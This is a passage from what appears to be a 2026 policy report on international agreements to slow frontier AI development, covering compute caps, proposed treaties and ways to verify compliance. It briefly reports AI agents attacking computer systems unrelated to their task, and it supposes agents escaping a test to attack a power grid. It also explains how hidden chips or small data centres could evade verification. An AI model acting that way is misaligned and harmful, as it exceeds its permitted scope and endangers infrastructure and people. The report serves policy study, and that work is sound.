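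*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of any AI system that used more than an agreed amount of computing power. Scher and colleagues develop this approach in much more detail. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

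A cap on computing power would not be enough, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, though they would allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

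The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that could later admit other powers. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If that failed, they could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Everyone would gain some protection from superintelligence that escaped human control. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents this protection as the interest all countries share.

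The draft does less to limit the power that AI already gives. It limits training, but an army could keep putting existing models into drones, and the country with the most chips could keep running the largest AI workforce. Scher and colleagues say that controlling how people use models would require more invasive measures.

### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

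Amodei went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to the task they were doing. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give independent evaluators about as much access as its own employees have.
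- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, so that step is leadership by example. The second step creates a club. Only the third would be synchronised action among rival powers, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates.

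In November he outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government block dangerous models, and it would bar a much more capable model from helping to improve later ones for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The waiting period would probably have a modest effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. *Dario Amodei quantifies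 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting computing power instead. Companies would publish audited figures on how they use their chips, and could devote no more than 15% of them to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would gain a year if it began in January 2027, and propose using that year to negotiate a more durable agreement.

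Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. He believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland expects the research to take many. But Chinese models are only about seven months behind on average, so even one extra year would exceed the American lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Amodei's answer that the United States can take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including three export-control bills he supports. Amodei's plan therefore depends more on keeping China behind than on getting its agreement.

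*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a slowdown that would need Chinese agreement from the start. In this scenario, which is a recommendation and not a forecast, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan is partly meant to prevent concentration of power, because Larsen, Dean and colleagues fear that a few people, or even one, could otherwise control the world's only superintelligent AI systems for several months.

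### Building it together

Rival countries could also share a single project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposal on Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

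The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but every founder would have access to a switch that could shut them down. Where possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so that the United States could not simply take the finished system.

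China could join later, but Forethought does not expect the United States to accept it as a founder. Any non-member that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. Non-members that did not stop would lose access to trade in AI. The original Intelsat did not prevent a split, since the Soviet Union and its allies founded their own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

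Outsiders would profit, but only a little. The project would reserve 10% of its equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. If there were 190 such countries and the project were worth $10 trillion, a country with 1% of the world's people would own a stake worth about $7.6 billion, or a little over $90 a person. The American stake would be worth about $15,000 a person, although the United States would have had to pay for it.

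Forethought suggests making the project's training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Advanced AI might then arrive sooner, but the project would have a longer lead in which to slow down. If China stayed out and tried to keep up, that lead could disappear.

### What middle-sized powers could do

Countries other than the United States and China could build their own frontier models together, as Abecassis and colleagues recommend, citing CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents. The European Union plans five large computing centres with over 100,000 AI chips each. If each chip matched an H100, the five centres together would have about 3% of the world's current AI computing power, so the partners would have to spend much more to stay near the frontier.

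Such a project restrains nobody, and it could make the race more dangerous by adding a competitor. It could still help synchronised action by giving its members bargaining power. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, and then threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or access to their markets. It admits that many such threats look unlikely today.

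The suppliers' leverage could be considerable. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown so fast that about 70% of it is less than a year old. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stopped supplying both superpowers, neither could keep expanding its computing power at the present rate for long. But all four depend on American military protection.

### Taxes and shared profits

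Coordinated taxation needs fewer participants than a pause, because a country that stays out of the 15% minimum tax on multinationals loses revenue to the others, while one that stays out of a pause may gain a lead. Coordinated taxation works less well when the country that stays out is also home to the companies, as the American exemption shows.

A tax also restrains AI less directly than a moratorium does. If every power taxed AI profits at 25%, they could still race to build weapons. But people would receive some of the gains from AI even if governments never agreed on how dangerous it was.

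| Design | What it limits | Who must join | What starts it | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Large training runs and research on more capable AI | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | Agreement between the two, perhaps built up in stages | People at risk from superintelligence, and owners of existing chips |
| Amodei's plan | The speed of AI research | American companies, then allies, then China | The first step is unconditional, and later ones need laws or talks | The public, and probably the leading companies |
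| *AI 2040* | Speed and secrecy | The United States and China | A deal between them | Companies and countries that are behind |
| Joint project | Frontier training outside the project | The United States and eight allies | A founding treaty | The United States, then the other founders |
| Middle-power coalition | Nothing at first | Enough countries to pay for it | Members' own decision | Its members |
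| Coordinated tax | Private profit | Countries with large markets or company headquarters | National laws | Governments that receive the revenue |

### A pledge with a threshold

A government that is willing to accept a limit but afraid to be the only one could sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Suppose the pledge is the 15% cap on computing power for AI research, and it takes effect once the signatories hold 80% of the world's AI compute. By recent estimates, the United States has 72%, China 10% and everyone else 18%.

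| Who signs | Combined share | Does the pledge take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| China and everyone else, without the United States | 28% | No |
| The United States and China | 82% | Yes |
| The United States and everyone else, without China | 90% | Yes |

The United States can block the pledge by staying out. China can't, but its absence could make the pledge worthless. If everyone else signed, the cap would bind 90% of the world's computing power while China, the second-strongest developer, kept developing and perhaps overtook the rest. A government that foresaw this would not sign, even though the threshold looked demanding.

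Raising the threshold to 95% would prevent the pledge from taking effect without China, but it would also let any group of countries with more than 5% of the world's compute block the pledge. A better rule would require 80% of compute and the signatures of both the United States and China.

When both signatures are essential, the pledge also changes each government's incentives. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country gained by racing while its rival held back. Here, if one country refuses to sign, its rival does not hold back either, so each government is choosing between joint restraint and a joint race. If the pledge is enforceable, even a government that would prefer to race alone should sign. A country whose signature is not essential still has a reason to stay out and benefit from everyone else's restraint.

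If a treaty cannot take effect without a particular country, that country can demand concessions for joining. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, refused. Russia, with 17%, could then decide whether the treaty took effect, and it ratified in 2004 after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold based on past shares can also leave out the countries that matter most later. Kyoto set no limit for China, whose emissions more than doubled between 1997 and 2010.

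Governments would also have to agree on how to count each country's chips. American companies own data centres abroad, which either the host country or the United States might claim. Chips smuggled into China could alone make up roughly 2% to 9% of the world's stock. A country could hide chips to avoid inspection or exaggerate its total to gain influence. Naming the essential countries makes these disputes less important.

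A small country that stays out is less of a problem, provided the signatories control what it needs. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could stop outsiders from building superintelligence, even if some countries didn't join. This would work against a country that has to import its chips, but much less well against China, which makes some of its own and already has a large stock.

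### What one country can do first

A single country can pass a law with a trigger clause, which postpones an obligation until some condition is met abroad. Many American states have similarly agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with 270 of the 538 electoral votes have joined. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and has lost nothing by waiting. But by 2024 the members had only 209 votes, which shows that a trigger clause can also go unused for many years.

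If a country's commitment depends on what others do, the condition has to be precise. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It never adopted the higher target, and governments could easily disagree about whether others' cuts were "comparable".

An AI law could have two parts. The first would take effect immediately, requiring audited figures on the use of computing power and giving evaluators access to the leading companies. These measures sacrifice little capability, and other governments would need them anyway before they could trust a limit. The second would impose the 15% cap once a condition was met, for example that both the United States and China had enacted the cap and inspectors had confirmed the figures. The law should also name the person or body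 that decides whether the condition has been met, because a president who disliked the cap might otherwise block it by never declaring the condition met.

Trigger clauses can release countries from promises too. A naval treaty of 1936 limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches but allowed 16 if Japan or Italy did not accept the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States fitted the larger guns. Britain had already committed to 14-inch guns for its next battleships and had to keep them. A country that closed chip factories in expectation of a treaty could likewise find its decision hard to reverse.

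Lifland would have the United States go further and pause AI research first, to gain time and show China it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China remained determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. A temporary pause is more convincing than a written offer because it requires a sacrifice, but it also uses up some of the lead the United States would need if the talks failed.

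Preparation may matter even if no government is ready to act. Chatham House argues that binding limits on the most advanced AI may become possible only after a crisis, as new banking rules did after 2008. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on giving early notice of such accidents. Chatham House warns that crises usually produce rules, but not necessarily good ones. A draft law with a sensible threshold, prepared in advance, would give ministers something better to adopt than a law written in a week.

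### Whose lead a freeze preserves

Many people in China see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to stay ahead. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a news report published before the two presidents met in September, quotes a Hong Kong professor who called Amodei's first essay "self-serving editorializing". He said the essay had appeared just as the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering".

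The suspicion that pacing would protect the American lead is reasonable. Amodei wrote that pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing that lead, and he wants to keep denying China advanced chips. But whether a limit preserves a lead depends on its form. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries halve their speed. China then needs 14 months to reach the current American level, and the United States is still ahead at that point. If both countries may advance only to a fixed ceiling, China reaches it a little later than the United States and the gap between their models closes.

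Scher and colleagues say that their moratorium would give up the American technological lead. But many existing models were trained with more compute than their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and companies could apparently keep using them. Chinese developers would not be allowed to train equivalents of the best American models. The United States would also keep its advantage in chips. China would have good reason to ask for access to existing models, or for the right to buy more chips for monitored uses, in return for signing. *AI 2040* addresses this imbalance more directly, by making research public and letting others catch up.

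Japan faced a similar choice over battleships. In 1922 it accepted a treaty that allowed it three tons for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. The Americans could have built far more ships without a treaty, so the bargain was fairly good for Japan. Many Japanese officers still resented it, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A country that is behind may accept an unequal limit for a while, especially if it would otherwise fall further behind, but the arrangement probably won't last if the country's people see it as a permanent ranking.

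Concessions that would satisfy China would make the agreement harder to accept in the United States. An American president would have to explain why the country should let a rival catch up. The most promising answer is that a lead of a few months provides little safety if the AI itself is dangerous or if China would sabotage it. Only people who believe one of those things will find this answer persuasive.

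### Companies that help write the rules

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI on the same day, around the start of December. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

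Leading companies could profit from a slowdown. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to develop more capable AI from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. It would spend less on research and have far more to sell, and its competitors would be unable to overtake it. Companies that agreed privately to slow down would look very much like a cartel. Extra supply might lower prices for customers, but fixed costs would still favour large firms, because a $5 million audit that is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue would ruin one with $10 million.

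A rule can be good even if companies support it for their own benefit. Some of Amodei's positions would also cost Anthropic money. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the rules. The better safeguard is for governments to set the limits, exempt small developers and tax some of the profit that leading companies gain from reduced competition. Governments would also have to hire people who understand the technology well enough to disagree with the companies.

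### What delay would cost

Slower progress would also delay new medicines and economic growth. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

Suppose a year of preparation also made human extinction less likely. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a reduction of 0.07 percentage points would save about as many lives on average as would be lost because of the delay. A year's delay could easily seem worthwhile to someone who puts the risk at 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, while someone who expects AI to develop like electricity might think it would save nobody. Each further year would need to reduce the risk further, so the case for one year does not automatically support a halt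 of several decades.

People would lose less if they could keep using existing AI and develop specialised medical systems, as the MIRI draft allows. A country would still have little reason to stay in an agreement that slowed its growth and gave it nothing in return. Access to existing models and a share of the profits could make up for some of the loss.

### An authority strong enough to enforce restraint

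An international body able to stop every dangerous AI project could abuse its power. The MIRI draft would let inspectors track chips, interview researchers and monitor the employment of people who had worked on forbidden topics. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but smaller groups might also do forbidden work with common hardware. If methods kept improving despite the ban, inspectors might eventually want to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues oppose such monitoring and want to restrict research early partly to avoid it.

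They reply that the present course is much more dangerous, because if a private company built superintelligence and could control it, between one and ten people might hold unprecedented power. This is a strong argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a much weaker one for someone who thinks the technology will spread slowly and give nobody dominance. On that view, the world would be accepting new surveillance to prevent something that was not going to happen.

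The danger also depends on what the authority controls. An agency that can only inspect data centres and shut them down could favour some countries or harass researchers, but it would have no superintelligence and would need governments to enforce its decisions. A joint project would hold the world's most powerful AI, so whoever took it over might not need anyone's help. This is partly why Forethought is hesitant about its own proposal. Splitting the weights and the off-switches among several countries would make a takeover harder, provided those countries remained independent enough to use them.

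Mutual vetoes offer some protection. Under the MIRI draft, a short-notice inspection would need consensus on the executive council, so at first neither the United States nor China could impose one on the other. But the two could act together against other countries, which would have no vote on the council until the two admitted them. Power would be less concentrated than under a single dominant state, though this might make little difference to people in Brazil or Nigeria.

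The rule for ending the agreement may matter as much as the rule for enforcing it. If members had to agree unanimously to lift the restrictions, one country that liked the existing order could keep them in place forever. If the restrictions expired every five years unless all the major powers renewed them, any one of those powers could end them. The second rule protects better against tyranny, but it gives governments a reason to keep a racing programme ready in case the agreement lapses.

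## What governments have agreed, and how compliance could be checked

A power that holds back only if its rivals do the same needs to know whether they are holding back. No major power has yet accepted an international limit on how capable its AI may become, so there is little to check. But in 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, and their leaders reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. A United Nations conference also decided to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons.

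To judge such an agreement, it helps to ask what it restrains, whom it binds, how the parties can check one another's compliance, and what happens if one of them violates it.

### The channel for AI incidents

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September during trade talks in the United States. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to hold another session in November and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

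Both governments published this agreement in almost the same words, as the statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same account. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where China wrote "AI". This difference is harmless for a hotline but could cause trouble in a treaty, because a limit on "superintelligence" might cover no existing system, while a limit on "AI" could cover software as simple as a spam filter.

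The agreement commits the United States and China to talk, but it doesn't restrain anyone's AI or place any duty on companies. Neither government has a way to check that the other reports every incident, and neither announced a penalty for failing to report one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. But officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The talks were still due on November 17.

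A channel like this could still prevent a war. Suppose AI agents escaped from a Chinese company's test and attacked an American power grid. Washington might assume that Beijing had ordered the attack. A warning from Beijing would at least give it another explanation to consider, though a government that had ordered a real attack could also call it an accident. The channel would also work only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

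Bessent expected the dialogue to go further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods could make it easier for governments to agree on a limit later, because they would measure danger in the same way. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps explains that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also regard AI as a means of competing with each other.

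### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both versions appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The broad version would require a person to take part in every drone strike, while the narrow one would allow a general to order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

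Neither version appears in China's accounts of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but did not refer to armed forces. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer account in Chinese, reports that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence" and that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relationship. It mentions no understanding on military AI.

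Xi may have agreed to something his government preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific promise. Either way, it would be hard to hold China to a commitment it has not acknowledged. A better precedent is the agreement between Xi and Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their accounts of their meeting, although neither offered a way to check compliance.

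*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. A lot depends on what "involved" means. Chinese state television has shown one soldier supervising more than 200 drones. If each of 200 drones found a target every ten minutes, the soldier would be involved in every decision but would have only three seconds for each, which is too little time to really decide.

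On the same trip, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position seems much more favorable to an international agreement, but calling for shared rules commits China to little until those rules include limits and inspections, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that slow the leader. Trump's position still allows for deals with China alone.

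Competition continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department took further steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to a "peace declaration" that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said it would not force any country to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

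### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most participating governments wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating such a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

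The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. It is a small step, because the experts had already been working on "elements of an instrument" since 2023 and may now write the instrument itself. The experts must also agree by consensus, so Russia and the United States can still block the result.

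The convention's recent record is discouraging. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. (Its parties did adopt rules in 2003 on clearing up unexploded munitions.) Its 1995 ban on blinding lasers is more encouraging, because governments adopted it before any army had used such lasers widely. It is too late to do the same for autonomous weapons, which both sides have used in Ukraine. The convention also applies only to armed conflict, so it would not cover police use of autonomous weapons.

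States that want a ban on autonomous weapons could write their own treaty without Russia and the United States. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, after talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only partial limits. More than 160 countries eventually joined and destroyed tens of millions of mines, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, which had never given them up. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could fail in the same way, with states that border Russia deciding they need the banned weapons.

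In the table, the Chemical Weapons Convention serves as a comparison.

| Agreement | What it restrains | Whom it binds | How the parties check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | The American and Chinese governments, politically | No published method | No published penalty |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, major military operations without human involvement | The two leaders, if China accepts that it exists | No published method | No published penalty |
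| UN decision, November 2026 | Nothing, until states adopt a text | States that later accept the text, if it is binding | Undecided | Undecided |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons | 193 states | Declarations, routine inspections and inspections on request | Loss of rights, sanctions by members, referral to the UN |

### Counting chips

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For limits on AI development, it would begin with chips, because training a frontier model requires a great many of them and very few factories can make them.

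A factory would give each chip a serial number and report where it went. Owners would report which chips they held and which they had sold or scrapped, and inspectors would compare the figures. Suppose factories had shipped 1,000,000 chips to a country, its owners declared 960,000, and recyclers could prove they had destroyed 25,000. Inspectors would then have to account for the other 15,000.

Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips would be enough for a serious violation of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At this speed, the chips would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, which is 100 times the draft treaty's limit.

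Existing chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million. A project using 10,000 chips, less than 1% of that difference, could go undetected. Foreign suppliers also can't count the chips China makes itself, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

This is a good reason to start a register early. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made before the register began will provide about 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. There would still be millions of them, however, and they could do the same forbidden work as new chips, only more slowly.

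### Finding data centres

Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. Each H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. A site with 100,000 needs ten times that, plus substations and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already uses such images and building permits to estimate how much power the largest American data centres consume.

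Smaller sites are much easier to hide. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would take 1,000 H100s about a month and draw 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large hospital might use. A government could also put the chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

A chip's response time could help to prove where it is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded challenge and receives the correct response within four milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip cannot be more than 400 kilometres away, which rules out Beijing. This works only if the chip holds a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine, and it can't locate a chip whose owner has disconnected it.

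A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia, which is why the American restrictions announced in November also covered overseas data centres. A treaty would have to give inspectors cloud providers' records as well as a list of data centres.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre serving a million customers looks much the same from outside as one training a forbidden model, so inspectors need some access to the computing work to tell them apart.

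In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance with rules on AI training without inspecting every chip. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the matching records. They could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether it led to the next saved copy.

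Random sampling works well against large projects. If a forbidden run uses 10,000 of a country's 1 million registered chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing all of them, so inspectors would catch the run about 95% of the time. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would catch it about 26% of the time with the same sample size. Sampling from the register would not detect a run on unregistered chips.

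Inspectors could also restrict the cables between chips, allowing fast connections within small groups and only slow ones between groups. The data centre could still run models, because a small group of chips is enough to answer a customer's question. It would be poorly suited to training them, because conventional training on thousands of chips requires the chips to exchange enormous amounts of data.

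Changes in how companies train models have made both methods less reliable. Developers now use much of their computing power to have a model attempt tasks and to reward it when it succeeds. During this training, the chips spend most of their time running the model, as they do when customers use it, and the work can be split among separate groups of chips.

Companies and governments will also worry that inspections could be used for espionage. In the 1990s, the United States used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government, which helped to discredit the inspections. A stolen copy of a model's weights would be worth far more than most of what inspectors saw in Iraq. One possible solution is a jointly built computer in a guarded room, which repeats the training and releases only the result of the check. Each side would have to trust that the other had not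 tampered with the computer, so engineers from both would need to choose its parts at random and take some of them apart.

### Why research is harder to check than training

A large training run is easier to detect than a better algorithm because it requires chips, power and months of work, all of which leave traces. The algorithm may be a page of mathematics that researchers can test on a few dozen chips, memorize, take abroad and describe to a colleague in conversation.

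Better algorithms also make training easier to hide. If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that now takes 1,000 chips running for a month to train will need only about 37 chips for a month in three years. Those would fit in five ordinary AI servers, which satellites could not find. Limits on training will therefore become harder to verify each year unless they also slow research, but limiting research requires inspectors to monitor people instead of machines.

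It is similarly hard to check that a developer has given up a model it already has. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch the developer delete one copy but could never be sure it was the only one.

Inspectors could enforce an agreement on large training runs with some confidence, but only for a few years. That may be long enough to be useful, but such an agreement would be a poor basis for a permanent ban unless progress in algorithms slows or governments accept much more intrusive monitoring.

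### Informants and intelligence agencies

Hidden projects are usually discovered when an informant reveals them or a spy agency finds them. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not declared to nuclear inspectors. An AI agreement could protect people who report violations, offer them rewards and asylum, and let inspectors interview researchers in private.

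Informants may not expose a secret project for years, even if it employs many people. If a project had 500 employees and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99%. But people in a secret programme do not act independently, because their employer selects them for loyalty, watches them together and may threaten their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected in 1989 and described it.

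Automation will probably make informants less useful. As AI systems do more of the research, a developer can run a large project with fewer people who know what it is for. The developer could also use the systems to monitor those people more closely.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, which makes them essential when a country refuses inspections. But a government that accuses a rival using secret information may have to reveal its source or ask others to take its word. Many governments would hesitate to accept such an accusation on trust after the United States wrongly claimed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

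### How long cheating would stay hidden

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating, but it has to detect cheating before it pays off. Suppose a secret project needs nine months to produce a useful lead, about as long as the 290-day training run, and inspectors have the same chance of finding it each quarter.

| Chance of detection each quarter | Still hidden after one quarter | After two | After three |
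|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 34% |

With an 80% chance of detection each quarter, the project stays hidden for all three quarters only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). With a 30% chance, it stays hidden about a third of the time. At 30%, a government would cheat only if it valued success about twice as much as it feared exposure. At 80%, it would have to value success 124 times as much.

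Other powers would also need time to respond. If they needed a full quarter to restart their own programmes, detection in the last quarter would come too late, so the relevant figures would be those after two quarters, 4% and 49%. Nuclear inspectors also take response time into account. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect within about a month if a country diverts enough separated plutonium for a bomb, because turning it into a weapon might not take much longer.

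Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong in combination. If chip counts, satellites and informants each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in any quarter, and failed independently, together they would have a 66% chance. The project would then have only a 4% chance of staying hidden for nine months.

But assuming independence is optimistic. If there is a 20% chance that a site is so well concealed that inspectors can never find it, and they otherwise find it at once, they still have an 80% chance of success in the first quarter. Looking again does not help, though, so the project survives 20% of the time instead of 0.8%. New kinds of evidence therefore help more than repeated use of the same kind.

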